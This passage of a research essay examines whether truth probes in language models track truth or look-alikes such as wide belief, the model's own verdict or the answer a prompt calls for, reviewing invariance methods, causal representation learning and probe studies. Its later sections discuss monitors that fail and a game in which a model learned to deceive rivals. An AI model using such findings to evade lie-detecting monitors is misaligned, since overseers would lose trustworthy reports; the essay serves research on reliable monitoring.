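The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments found a match even in untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", so that the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear map, they matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

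The obvious answer is therefore to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. This assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They note that researchers debating how complex a probe should be faced the same difficulty and never resolved it.

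Geiger and colleagues instead judge a match between a network and an algorithm by whether it generalises. If a child has learned to compare two comparisons, the same algorithm should work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A match that reflects how the network works should help us predict its behaviour on such new inputs, but we have little reason to expect this of an artificial match. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear methods helped to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. Testing on ordinary held-out examples is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues' random networks also passed that test.

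Geiger and colleagues also see something positive in the theorem, because it describes how, in principle, to control a network in terms people understand. They are inclined to accept that, for someone interested only in one fixed task, this is all there is to carrying out an algorithm. That standard seems too weak for a monitor, because its users need to know what it will do with statements unlike those in the test.

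Neither answer settles whether a feature refers to truth or to widespread belief. A single direction is already about as restricted as a map can be, and truth, widespread belief and every weighted sum of the two can each have their own direction.

### A mixture that the model relies on

Suppose the later layers of a model receive only the earlier mixture of truth and wide belief, T + 0.5N, and the model answers "TRUE" whenever this score is above 0.75. The true statements about Tokyo and Reno score 1.5 and 1, and the false statements about the Great Wall and Baghdad score 0.5 and 0, so the model answers correctly on all four.

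This score passes most of the tests that researchers use. It carries information about truth, and replacing it with a constant would make the model's verdicts useless. It can also be wrong. If something in the context raises the score of the Great Wall sentence to 0.8, the model answers "TRUE", and lowering the score corrects the verdict. If researchers copy the score from any of the four statements into the run on any other, the model gives the right verdict for the statement they copied from. So the hypothesis that the score stands for truth has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even on pairs where truth and popularity differ.

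This accuracy measure misses the mixture because it counts only verdicts, which, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, means applying a threshold to a continuous quantity. Suppose the log odds of "TRUE" rise in proportion to the score. Copying Tokyo's score into the run on Reno then raises the log odds half as much as changing a falsehood into an equally popular truth would, even though both statements were already true. Measuring the change in log odds therefore reveals the mixture when counting verdicts doesn't.

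The difference also matters in practice. The Great Wall sentence is 0.25 below the threshold, while the Baghdad sentence is 0.75 below it. If a developer adds 0.3 to every score to make the model less sceptical, the model will start to accept popular myths but still reject unpopular falsehoods.

Unlike a probe, the edits show that the model relies on this score for its verdicts, but they don't show that the score stands for truth. Only one number reaches the later layers, so no activation edit at that point can change truth's contribution without also changing popularity's. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to vary truth and popularity separately in the model's input.

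## Can interventions in many environments separate a property from its look-alikes?

Researchers can vary truth and wide belief separately, without editing any text, by collecting statements from environments where the two are correlated to different degrees, such as a school quiz, a medical reference work and a list of surprising facts. A truth feature should have the same relation to truth in all of them. A feature for wide belief will seem to track truth well in the quiz but poorly in the list of surprising facts. Statisticians call a relation that stays the same across environments invariant, and have worked out roughly how many environments it takes to find one.

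### A relation that stays the same

Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let N be +1 for a widely believed statement and −1 for any other. Suppose that in each environment half the statements are true and half are widely believed. The correlation c between T and N is then 0.8 if they match for 90% of statements and 0.2 if they match for 60%.

Suppose also that a model's activations contain two numbers. One carries truth with some noise, and the other carries wide belief exactly:

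a = T + noise of variance 1, and b = N

The best straight-line prediction of T from one number multiplies that number by a slope equal to its covariance with T divided by its variance. The slope for a is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 whatever the value of c, while the slope for b is c, which changes with the environment. The last two columns below show the average squared error of two fixed rules. For comparison, always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

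| Environment | c | Slope from a | Slope from b | Error of 0.5a | Error of 0.8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School quiz | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Reference work | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| Surprising facts | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.50 | 2.92 |

Someone who had only the quiz would prefer b, because b has no noise. An ordinary probe fitted to both numbers in the quiz gives a weight of 0.26 to a and 0.59 to b. The evidence against b appears only when we compare environments.

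Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a method for finding the causes of an outcome Y. They assume that some set of measured variables predicts Y by the same rule in every environment e:

Yᵉ = μ + γ · Xᵉ + εᵉ

The weights γ are zero for variables outside the set, and the noise ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in the set. The direct causes of Y form such a set if nobody has intervened on Y itself. In one collection of gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more after knockouts than under ordinary conditions. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant.

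Invariant causal prediction is conservative because it tests every possible set of variables and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. On the list of cities, where truth and wide belief always coincide, the set containing only a passes, and so does the set containing only b. These sets share no variables, so the method reports nothing.

The method needs variables that someone has already separated, and a model's activations don't come that way. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore search for the variables too. A function Φ turns the input into a representation, w turns the representation into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. They want to

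minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best choice for Φ in every environment at once

This is hard to compute, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty, with λ setting its strength:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures whether slightly larger or smaller predictions would reduce the error in that environment. For the rule 0.5a it is zero everywhere. For 0.5b it is −0.3 in the quiz, where larger predictions would reduce the error, and +0.3 in the reference work, where smaller ones would. If we merge the two sources, these cancel and 0.5b looks like the best use of b. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling data from different sources because it removes the differences between them. If cows stand on green pasture in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the difference is evidence that pasture isn't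 part of what makes something a cow.

### Features are effects of what they stand for

These methods look for causes of the label, whereas a truth feature is an effect of it, or at least a reading of it. The difference matters more than it may seem. In a worked example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect:

Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

When the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y both rise from 10 to 20, the slope for predicting Y from X₁ stays at 1, but the slope for predicting Y from X₂ rises from 0.952 to 0.976. The method therefore keeps X₁, the cause of Y, and discards X₂, an effect of Y. But a = T + noise has the same form as X₂.

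The slope from a stayed at 1/2 in the table only because half the statements were true in every environment. If 90% of them are true, the variance of T falls from 1 to 0.36, and the slope becomes 0.36/1.36 = 0.26. The slope also depends on the noise. If the model knows less about medieval history than about geography, and the noise variance for history is 4, the slope for history is 1/5. In both cases, a feature that does track truth would fail the test. Researchers can balance true and false statements within each source, but they can't give the model equal knowledge of every subject.

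It helps to measure how much the average score changes with truth, rather than predicting truth from the score. The average of a is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, whatever the balance or the noise, while in balanced data the average of b is c for true statements and −c for false ones. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) mentions a related family of methods, which requires a representation to have the same distribution for each label in every environment. For probes, comparing the average scores of true and false statements seems the safer test.

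### Two look-alikes can fool two environments

Now suppose there are two look-alikes, N₁ for wide belief and N₂ for confident wording. Both are ±1, the activations carry both without noise, and they are independent of each other once we know T. If their correlations with truth are c₁ and c₂, their sum has variance 2 + 2c₁c₂ and predicts T with the slope

(c₁ + c₂) / (2 + 2c₁c₂)

| Environment | Slope from N₁ | Slope from N₂ | Slope from N₁ + N₂ |
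|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2.32 ≈ 0.43 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/2.32 ≈ 0.43 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |

With only the first two environments, each look-alike alone fails the test, but the sum passes. A finer statistical test of the sum wouldn't help, because swapping N₁ and N₂ turns one environment into the other and leaves the sum unchanged.

Worse, a method that selects the most accurate invariant predictor will include the sum. In both environments, the best predictor using both a and the sum has weights of 0.36 on a and 0.27 on the sum. Its error is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for a alone.

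The third environment reveals the sum, but not every third environment would. If we built one by taking half its statements from each of the first two sources, the slope would be 0.43 again.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, each look-alike is a number whose average shifts with the label by an amount specific to the environment. A mixture with weights p passes if its total shift, relative to the noise, is the same everywhere:

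p · μₑ = σₑ² × (the same constant in every environment)

Here μₑ lists the shifts in environment e and σₑ² is the noise variance. Each environment adds one equation, and there are as many unknown weights as look-alikes. With d look-alike dimensions and d or fewer environments, the equations generally have a solution, so some mixture passes and predicts the label better than the target's own features do. With more than d environments, only the target's features pass, apart from degenerate cases, so a hundred look-alikes need 101 environments. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only look-alikes can also pass, and it predicts better than the correct one wherever the look-alikes are informative enough.

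An earlier, stricter bound from Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than d − r + d/r environments for a representation of rank r in d-dimensional data. For a single direction among 4,096 activations, that means more than 8,191. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. Both bounds assume that the observed data are a linear function of the hidden properties.

Having enough environments doesn't help if the test for invariance is too weak. In the example, the score a + 0.38(N₁ + N₂) predicts T with a slope of about 0.45 in all three environments. Its errors are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.47, all lower than the 0.50 of a alone, so a method that checks only slopes would choose it. Comparing averages reveals the problem, because the score averages 1.38 for true statements in the first two environments and 1.19 in the third. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports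 a similar failure with only two yes-or-no inputs. The training environments were representative enough, but the linear form of the method failed because it accepts predictors that violate the full definition of invariance, which requires the average label at each value of the representation to be the same in every environment.

### Agreement in the environments tested

When the data depend on the hidden properties in a nonlinear way, counting equations no longer works. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the look-alikes near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. It differs from the ideal predictor on only a tiny fraction of the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. That fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of look-alike dimensions grows. In a new environment where the look-alikes' correlations reverse, the predictor can be wrong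 more than 97% of the time.

A linear probe can't act as such a predictor by itself, but the layers below it compute a highly nonlinear function of the text. If the model processes legal documents differently, for example, a direction that tracks truth in quizzes, reference works and news reports could track something else in them.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, ask when agreement in the observed environments does extend to new ones. They compare two complete accounts of how hidden concepts produce the data, and describe each environment e by how it changes the probability of a concept value z from a baseline environment:

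log p(z | e) − log p(z | baseline)

Two accounts that fit all the observed environments must assign them the same changes, once we translate one account's concepts into the other's. They agree about a new environment exactly when the same translation works there too. Suppose one environment changes the subject to medicine, another makes misconceptions more common, and a third is a collection of medical misconceptions. If the change in the third is the sum of the first two under both accounts, then accounts that agree on the first two environments must also agree on the third. If medicine has its own kind of misconceptions, the change in the third environment isn't that sum, and only data from that environment can decide between the accounts.

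### Recovering every hidden variable

Invariance methods look for one target and treat everything else as a nuisance. Causal representation learning tries to recover all the hidden variables behind the data and how they influence one another. Data from a single environment is generally not enough for this, as the earlier example of two bell curves with interchangeable mixtures showed, but interventions on the hidden variables can make them identifiable.

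"Identifiable" here usually means identifiable up to relabelling and rescaling. If the hidden variables are truth and popularity, the method may return popularity first and truth second, with one of them doubled or reversed in sign. Identifiability in this sense rules out mixtures such as T + 0.5N, but someone still has to decide which recovered variable is truth, using labelled examples or its causal role.

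In March 2026, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, proved that surprisingly few environments can suffice. Their model has two equations:

X = BZ and Z = AᵀZ + ν

In the first, the observed numbers X are a linear mixture of d hidden variables Z. In the second, each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise ν. One can recover the hidden variables, the causal graph that connects them, the mixing matrix B, and the unknown targets of the interventions in each environment. This takes a number of environments that grows only as fast as log d.

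Changing several variables at once reduces the number of environments needed. The theorem requires that for every pair of variables, we intervene on the first but not the second in some environment, and on the second but not the first in another. With four environments, we can meet this condition for six variables by intervening on each in a different pair of environments (1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on). In general, K environments can separate as many variables as there are ways to choose half of the environments, rounding down if K is odd. Twelve environments allow 924 variables and thirteen allow 1,716, so a thousand variables need thirteen environments, plus one without interventions. If we changed only one variable in each environment, the number of environments required would grow in proportion to the number of variables, d. No method can do better than order log d, even when all the variables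 are visible and the intervention targets are known.

Applied to a language model, X would be the activations and Z the concepts behind them. The theorem's assumptions fit this case unevenly.

| Assumption | How it fares in a language model |
|---|---|
| The activations are a fixed linear mixture of the hidden variables, without noise | Perhaps roughly true, in some layers and contexts |
| No variable's direction is a combination of the others', so there are at most as many variables as activations | Doubtful, since models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons |
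| The variables influence one another linearly and without loops | Unknown, and unnatural for yes-or-no properties |
| One environment has no interventions | Ordinary text can serve |
| Interventions separate every pair of variables | Researchers can arrange this for properties they have named |
| An intervention holds a variable constant and cuts it off from its causes | Choosing texts doesn't do this |
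| Between two noise settings, each variable's own noise changes by a different ratio | Nobody can check this directly |

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough support for linear mixing. It shows that, under three conditions, the representation from which a model predicts the next token is approximately a linear mixture of log-probabilities, each for one value of one concept given the text. The model's vocabulary must be varied enough, the text must almost determine the concepts, and changing the next token must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The second condition is plausible for tense or topic, but less so for a writer's honesty, which often can't be determined from a short text. Even when all three hold, the activations mix the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text, not the concepts themselves. The mixture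 may also vary with context. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept differs greatly between contexts, so assuming a single fixed matrix B seems optimistic.

The assumption about interventions is easy to overlook, because selecting texts resembles intervening on them. Suppose half of all statements are true, and people widely believe 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If we keep only the widely believed statements, 90% of our sample is true. An intervention on belief, such as a campaign that made everyone accept every statement, would leave the share of true statements at 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly warn that splitting a data set by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one was looking for. Input edits are closer to real interventions, but they can't change how widely a statement is believed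 without changing the statement.

The theorem is still useful for designing experiments, because it suggests that researchers who want to separate many named properties should vary them in overlapping groups. This takes far fewer data sets than varying them one by one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the directions they find in a language model are the hidden variables. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) obtains such a guarantee for image generators in a different way, by assuming that each concept depends directly on only a few others.

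### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these assumptions by studying what changes between two texts. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts, of which only three differ. Everything the texts share cancels when we subtract one text's activation vector from the other's. The method therefore allows a model to represent more concepts than it has activations, as long as few enough concepts vary in the data.

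A sparse shift autoencoder learns to compress each difference vector δ into a short list of numbers r(δ) and to rebuild the vector from the list, written q(r(δ)). Training minimises

average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², with the average number of non-zero entries in r(δ) at most β

The limit on non-zero entries separates the concepts. Suppose that truth alone changes in a third of the pairs, popularity alone in another third, and both in the rest, by amounts that vary continuously. Describing a pair takes (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 numbers on average with one direction for each property, but 2 with the sum and difference of those directions, so the limit favours the separate directions. If every pair changes both properties, either description takes 2 numbers, and the limit favours neither.

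The proof of identifiability rests on this reasoning. It assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, that the varying concepts have linearly independent directions, and that, for each varying concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged collectively change all the others. Every pair may change several concepts, and the concepts may be correlated, but no two may always change together. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic as their example in the paper that sorts causal claims by evidence. If natural variation always changes both, the method recovers something that reflects neither of them separately. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

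The proof also assumes that the amounts of change vary continuously, which fits truth poorly because a statement is either true or false. Suppose we pair statements at random from a balanced set in which truth and wide belief match 90% of the time. Both properties differ in 41% of the pairs, and each differs alone in 9%. With a separate direction for each property, describing the change in a pair takes 1.00 nonzero numbers on average. With one direction that changes both properties and another that changes truth alone, it takes only 0.69, because when both properties change, they nearly always switch on together or off together. For strict yes-or-no properties, the sparsest description can therefore contain a mixture even though each property sometimes changes alone. Real activations probably shift by varying amounts, which makes the problem less severe, but the problem is still a good reason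 to test the method on known look-alikes before trusting it.

The published tests used Gemma-2-2B and measured the correlation between each labelled concept and its best-matching learned feature, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing sparse autoencoder (GemmaScope) | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
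| Two concepts that may change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

No pair in the first row's data set differs in more than one concept, so the pairing itself accounts for much of the apparent success in separating a property from its look-alikes. On the four sets of natural text, the method's gain over an ordinary sparse autoencoder was smaller, and a probe with access to the labels beat both. A further test is more encouraging, because a direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better on that test than simple baselines.

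### How much correlation can each method tolerate?

In December 2025, Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested several methods on the same look-alikes in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They made one pair of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, increasingly correlated in the training data. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a feature that had mixed the two values would score worse on them.

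The scores of linear probes and SpADE, a kind of sparse autoencoder designed for irregularly shaped concepts, held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5. Both did worse at higher correlations, although probes remained the most accurate method until the correlation reached 0.9. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders held steady even at a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best architecture, look-alikes may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

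That is too optimistic for a case like truth and wide belief. The result at 1.0 seems to contradict the theory that two concepts that always change together can't be separated, a limit Mueller and colleagues accept. The reason is probably how they built the data. They favoured positive sentences within the science domain but kept all three sentiments equally common in the other domains. If the four domains are equally common and every science sentence is positive, half of all sentences are positive, and the two labels correlate at only 0.58. A positive and a negative news sentence still differ in sentiment while neither is about science. The sparse shift autoencoders learned from randomly drawn pairs, which included many such differences. The list of cities has no comparable pairs, because no statement on it is both widely believed and false.

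Mueller and colleagues also checked whether features that looked separate could change one concept at a time. For each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest normal activity, and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts had moved. They define

selectivity = effect on the intended concept / sum of the effects on all other concepts

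Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder and two language models, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 left the pattern much the same, so that correlation can't be the main reason for the side effects. The features also didn't interfere with one another, since the effect of steering two at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

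Five times the highest normal activity is a very large edit, which may cause some of the side effects. Others may occur because the model infers one concept from another. The sentences combined sentiment and domain at random, but the language models had learned from ordinary text, in which the two may well go together. If a model infers one concept from another, steering the first will change both, even if the direction used represents only that concept. In the Great Wall example, raising a truth feature might likewise raise the model's estimate of how many people accept the claim, because people accept most true claims. One way to check would be to state in the prompt that hardly anybody believes the claim. This should weaken an inference from truth to popularity, whereas a direction that mixes the two should still change both.

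## Do truth probes refer to truth?

Researchers have come closer to collecting evidence from many environments for truth than for any other property. They have tested truth probes on negated sentences, sums, fiction, exam questions and conversations in which the user is wrong. Each setting separates truth from some of the properties that correlate with it, but not from others.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

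In a discouraging early test, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small nonlinear probes on LLaMA 30b with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not in the training set. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were 37% to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

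They also gave a reason to expect such failures. Researchers can train a probe only on statements that they can label with confidence, so the true ones will also be easy to verify, acceptable to scientists and so on. A shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, lists eleven properties that a probe could have tracked instead of truth and still done well on their original data, including "true and contains no negation" and "believed by most Westerners". More varied training data can rule out some of these properties but not all of them, because researchers would eventually need statements that they don't know how to label.

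Training a probe without labels doesn't solve this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give outputs for a statement and its negation that add up to 1 and aren't both near 0.5. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%. Even a perfect result would have been ambiguous, because a probe that tracks whether a statement is widely believed would also meet both conditions for any well-known fact.

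Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark obtained better results with simpler statements. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. They also checked whether their probes were just detecting probable text. A statement's truth and its log probability correlated at 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities but at −0.63 for negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some data sets of this kind, so a probe that works on both affirmative and negated sentences must be using something other than probability.

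Their activation edits are weaker evidence. Let D be the model's average probability of answering "TRUE" minus its average probability of answering "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction while the model read false statements, and computed

effect = (D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.5 for edited false ones, the effect is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. A value of 1 means that the model accepts the edited falsehoods as confidently as real truths. They also did the reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements. These are the results for directions computed as a difference of averages:

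| Data behind the direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The last direction was a poor guide to truth, yet in the 70B model it was more effective than the direction from the cities dataset at making the model accept false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is likely because they tested every edit on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Testing the same edits on negated statements would have been more informative.

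How well a truth probe works on new data sets depends heavily on its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which the accuracy of probes trained on a single data set dropped by about 25% on others, while probes trained on more than 40 data sets generalized well.

### What happens at the word "not"

Also in 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for the failures under negation in *Truth is Universal*. On their account, truth moves the activations along two directions, g and q. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from whatever else the sentence contributes, the activations are then

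h = τg + τpq

For affirmative statements this is τ(g + q), so a probe trained on them will have roughly the direction g + q. For negated statements, h = τ(g − q). If g and q are perpendicular, the probe's score on these is

τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

The probe works if g is longer than q, fails if they are equally long, and gets nearly everything backwards if q is longer. A classifier built to handle both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

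The product τp is 1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −1 otherwise. For example, "Beijing is not in China" is false and negated, so τp = (−1)(−1) = 1, the same as for "Beijing is in China". For statements like these, whether the sentence would be true without the "not" is hard to tell apart from whether the two names are closely associated.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7 of 32, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g only 9%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers g explained more. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10, although from layer 8 they were almost perfect on affirmative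 ones. In the middle layers they worked on both. Someone who probed only layer 8, using only affirmative sentences, could therefore have mistaken a direction that was mostly q for a truth direction.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of that last model. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some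 of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later. The choice of layer can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, though, since they probed the last layers of their model.

Other tests by Bao and colleagues do support a common truth feature in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions. When the prompt included worked examples with wrong answers, the probes still judged the final answer about equally well. On a copy of the model with random weights, their AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.58, so the words alone don't explain the success. On trivia, however, the model's sampled answers were right 55% of the time, and those the probe accepted were right only 64% of the time. It accepted 80% of all answers, so it rejected only about a third of the wrong ones.

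### Five kinds of truth, and some harder statements

Ying and colleagues wrote new sets of statements for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and generalized well to the other four.

Two of the five sets make truth a doubtful referent, although this result looks like strong support for a single truth feature. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true, even though Frodo never existed. The labels on the ethical statements depend on what people generally recognise as ethical. The property shared by the five sets is closer to being what a well-informed person would accept. Wide belief also fits all five about as well as truth does. The broader the range of statements on which a probe works, the less likely it is to track correspondence to the world.

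The similarity between directions can mislead in both directions. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version weighted by how much the activations vary explained 98%:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the weighted one is 0.98 because the second coordinate barely varies. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so we should expect it to predict accuracy. The example shows that a low ordinary cosine is not enough to infer separate truth features.

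Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty instead of subject. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Boston is in the United States" failed on sentences stating how many of three or more listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five. Similarly, an arithmetic probe trained on two operations scored about 0.65 on three. These failures could mean that the model represents truth differently when it has to count, or that it couldn't work out the answer. Even a probe trained on lists of five reached only about 0.75, and Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work.

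Their results with instructions are harder to explain by the model's ignorance. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question often did much worse, even on sentences the model had no trouble with. But with the question in place, probes trained on arithmetic were almost perfect on simple facts, which they hadn't been without it. The question seems to make the model compute correctness in a more general way. If so, whether there is one truth feature or several depends partly on the prompt.

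### Truth or the model's own verdict

A model's verdict on a statement is usually right, which makes the verdict itself a look-alike. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered maths and film questions eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model in a separate step whether it believed that answer was correct. Confident replies produced four groups:

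| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

Group B contains correct answers that the model judges wrong, and group C contains wrong answers that it judges correct. A probe for correctness should therefore score B higher, while a probe for the model's verdict should score C higher. Lu took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers on one subject and tested that direction on the other. In all eight tests it ranked C above B, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the question about the model's belief appeared.

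Lu then tried to separate the two properties by averaging over the groups. The verdict direction carried over between maths and films in every case (0.57 to 0.93), but the correctness direction always scored below chance (0.17 to 0.44), so it also followed the verdict on the conflict cases.

That doesn't mean that the models carry no separate information about correctness. Suppose correctness moves the activations by an amount α along direction c, and the verdict moves them by β along direction j, both of length 1. The difference between an example from B and one from C is then 2αc − 2βj. Along c it is

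2α − 2β(c · j)

With α = 1, β = 3 and an overlap of 0.5, this is 2 − 3 = −1. Even a perfect estimate of the correctness direction would rank the two groups in the wrong order, because it also picks up part of the verdict's larger effect. A direction perpendicular to j might do better. Lu tested only directions computed from averages and didn't rule this out.

A feature that follows the model's verdict may also still refer to truth. In a mistaken model, a truth feature would be active on exactly the wrong answers that the model endorses, as with the Great Wall sentence. We could distinguish a fallible truth feature from an endorsement feature by looking at matters of taste. If the same direction is active when the model endorses a film as delightful, the feature is better labelled endorsement. Lu cites earlier work that found a shared dimension for evaluations and agreement with factual claims,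 which suggests that endorsement is the better label. The distinction matters less for a monitor, since neither feature would reveal a mistake that the model doesn't recognise.

### Truth or the answer that the prompt calls for

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a small game in which another look-alike can match truth perfectly. The prompt tells a model whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the game rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The list of cities has the same problem, but here the researcher can create cases where the two differ by making the user a rival.

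In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive every rival, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rivals because it almost perfectly tracked the answer the game called for. Someone who took it for a truth probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth, even though a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. However, the second probe also had twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the flag's value, it may only have decoded a stored copy of that digit.

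Perfect aliasing doesn't always make a probe track the wrong property. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, probes trained on allies scored 0.82 and 0.97 for truth. Retraining a probe can also make a model appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen instructions and trained a new probe on allies for each. The new probes' AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while a single unchanged probe never fell below 0.875.

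Ying and colleagues separated truth from the expected answer in ordinary statements by asking the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, who would be expected to say false things. They labelled true statements as lies because these violate the user's expectation. With these reversed labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for meeting expectations should have one near 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth reached only about 0.55. A probe that tracked both properties equally would score 0.5, because they cancel out here, but so would a probe that tracked neither under such a strange prompt.

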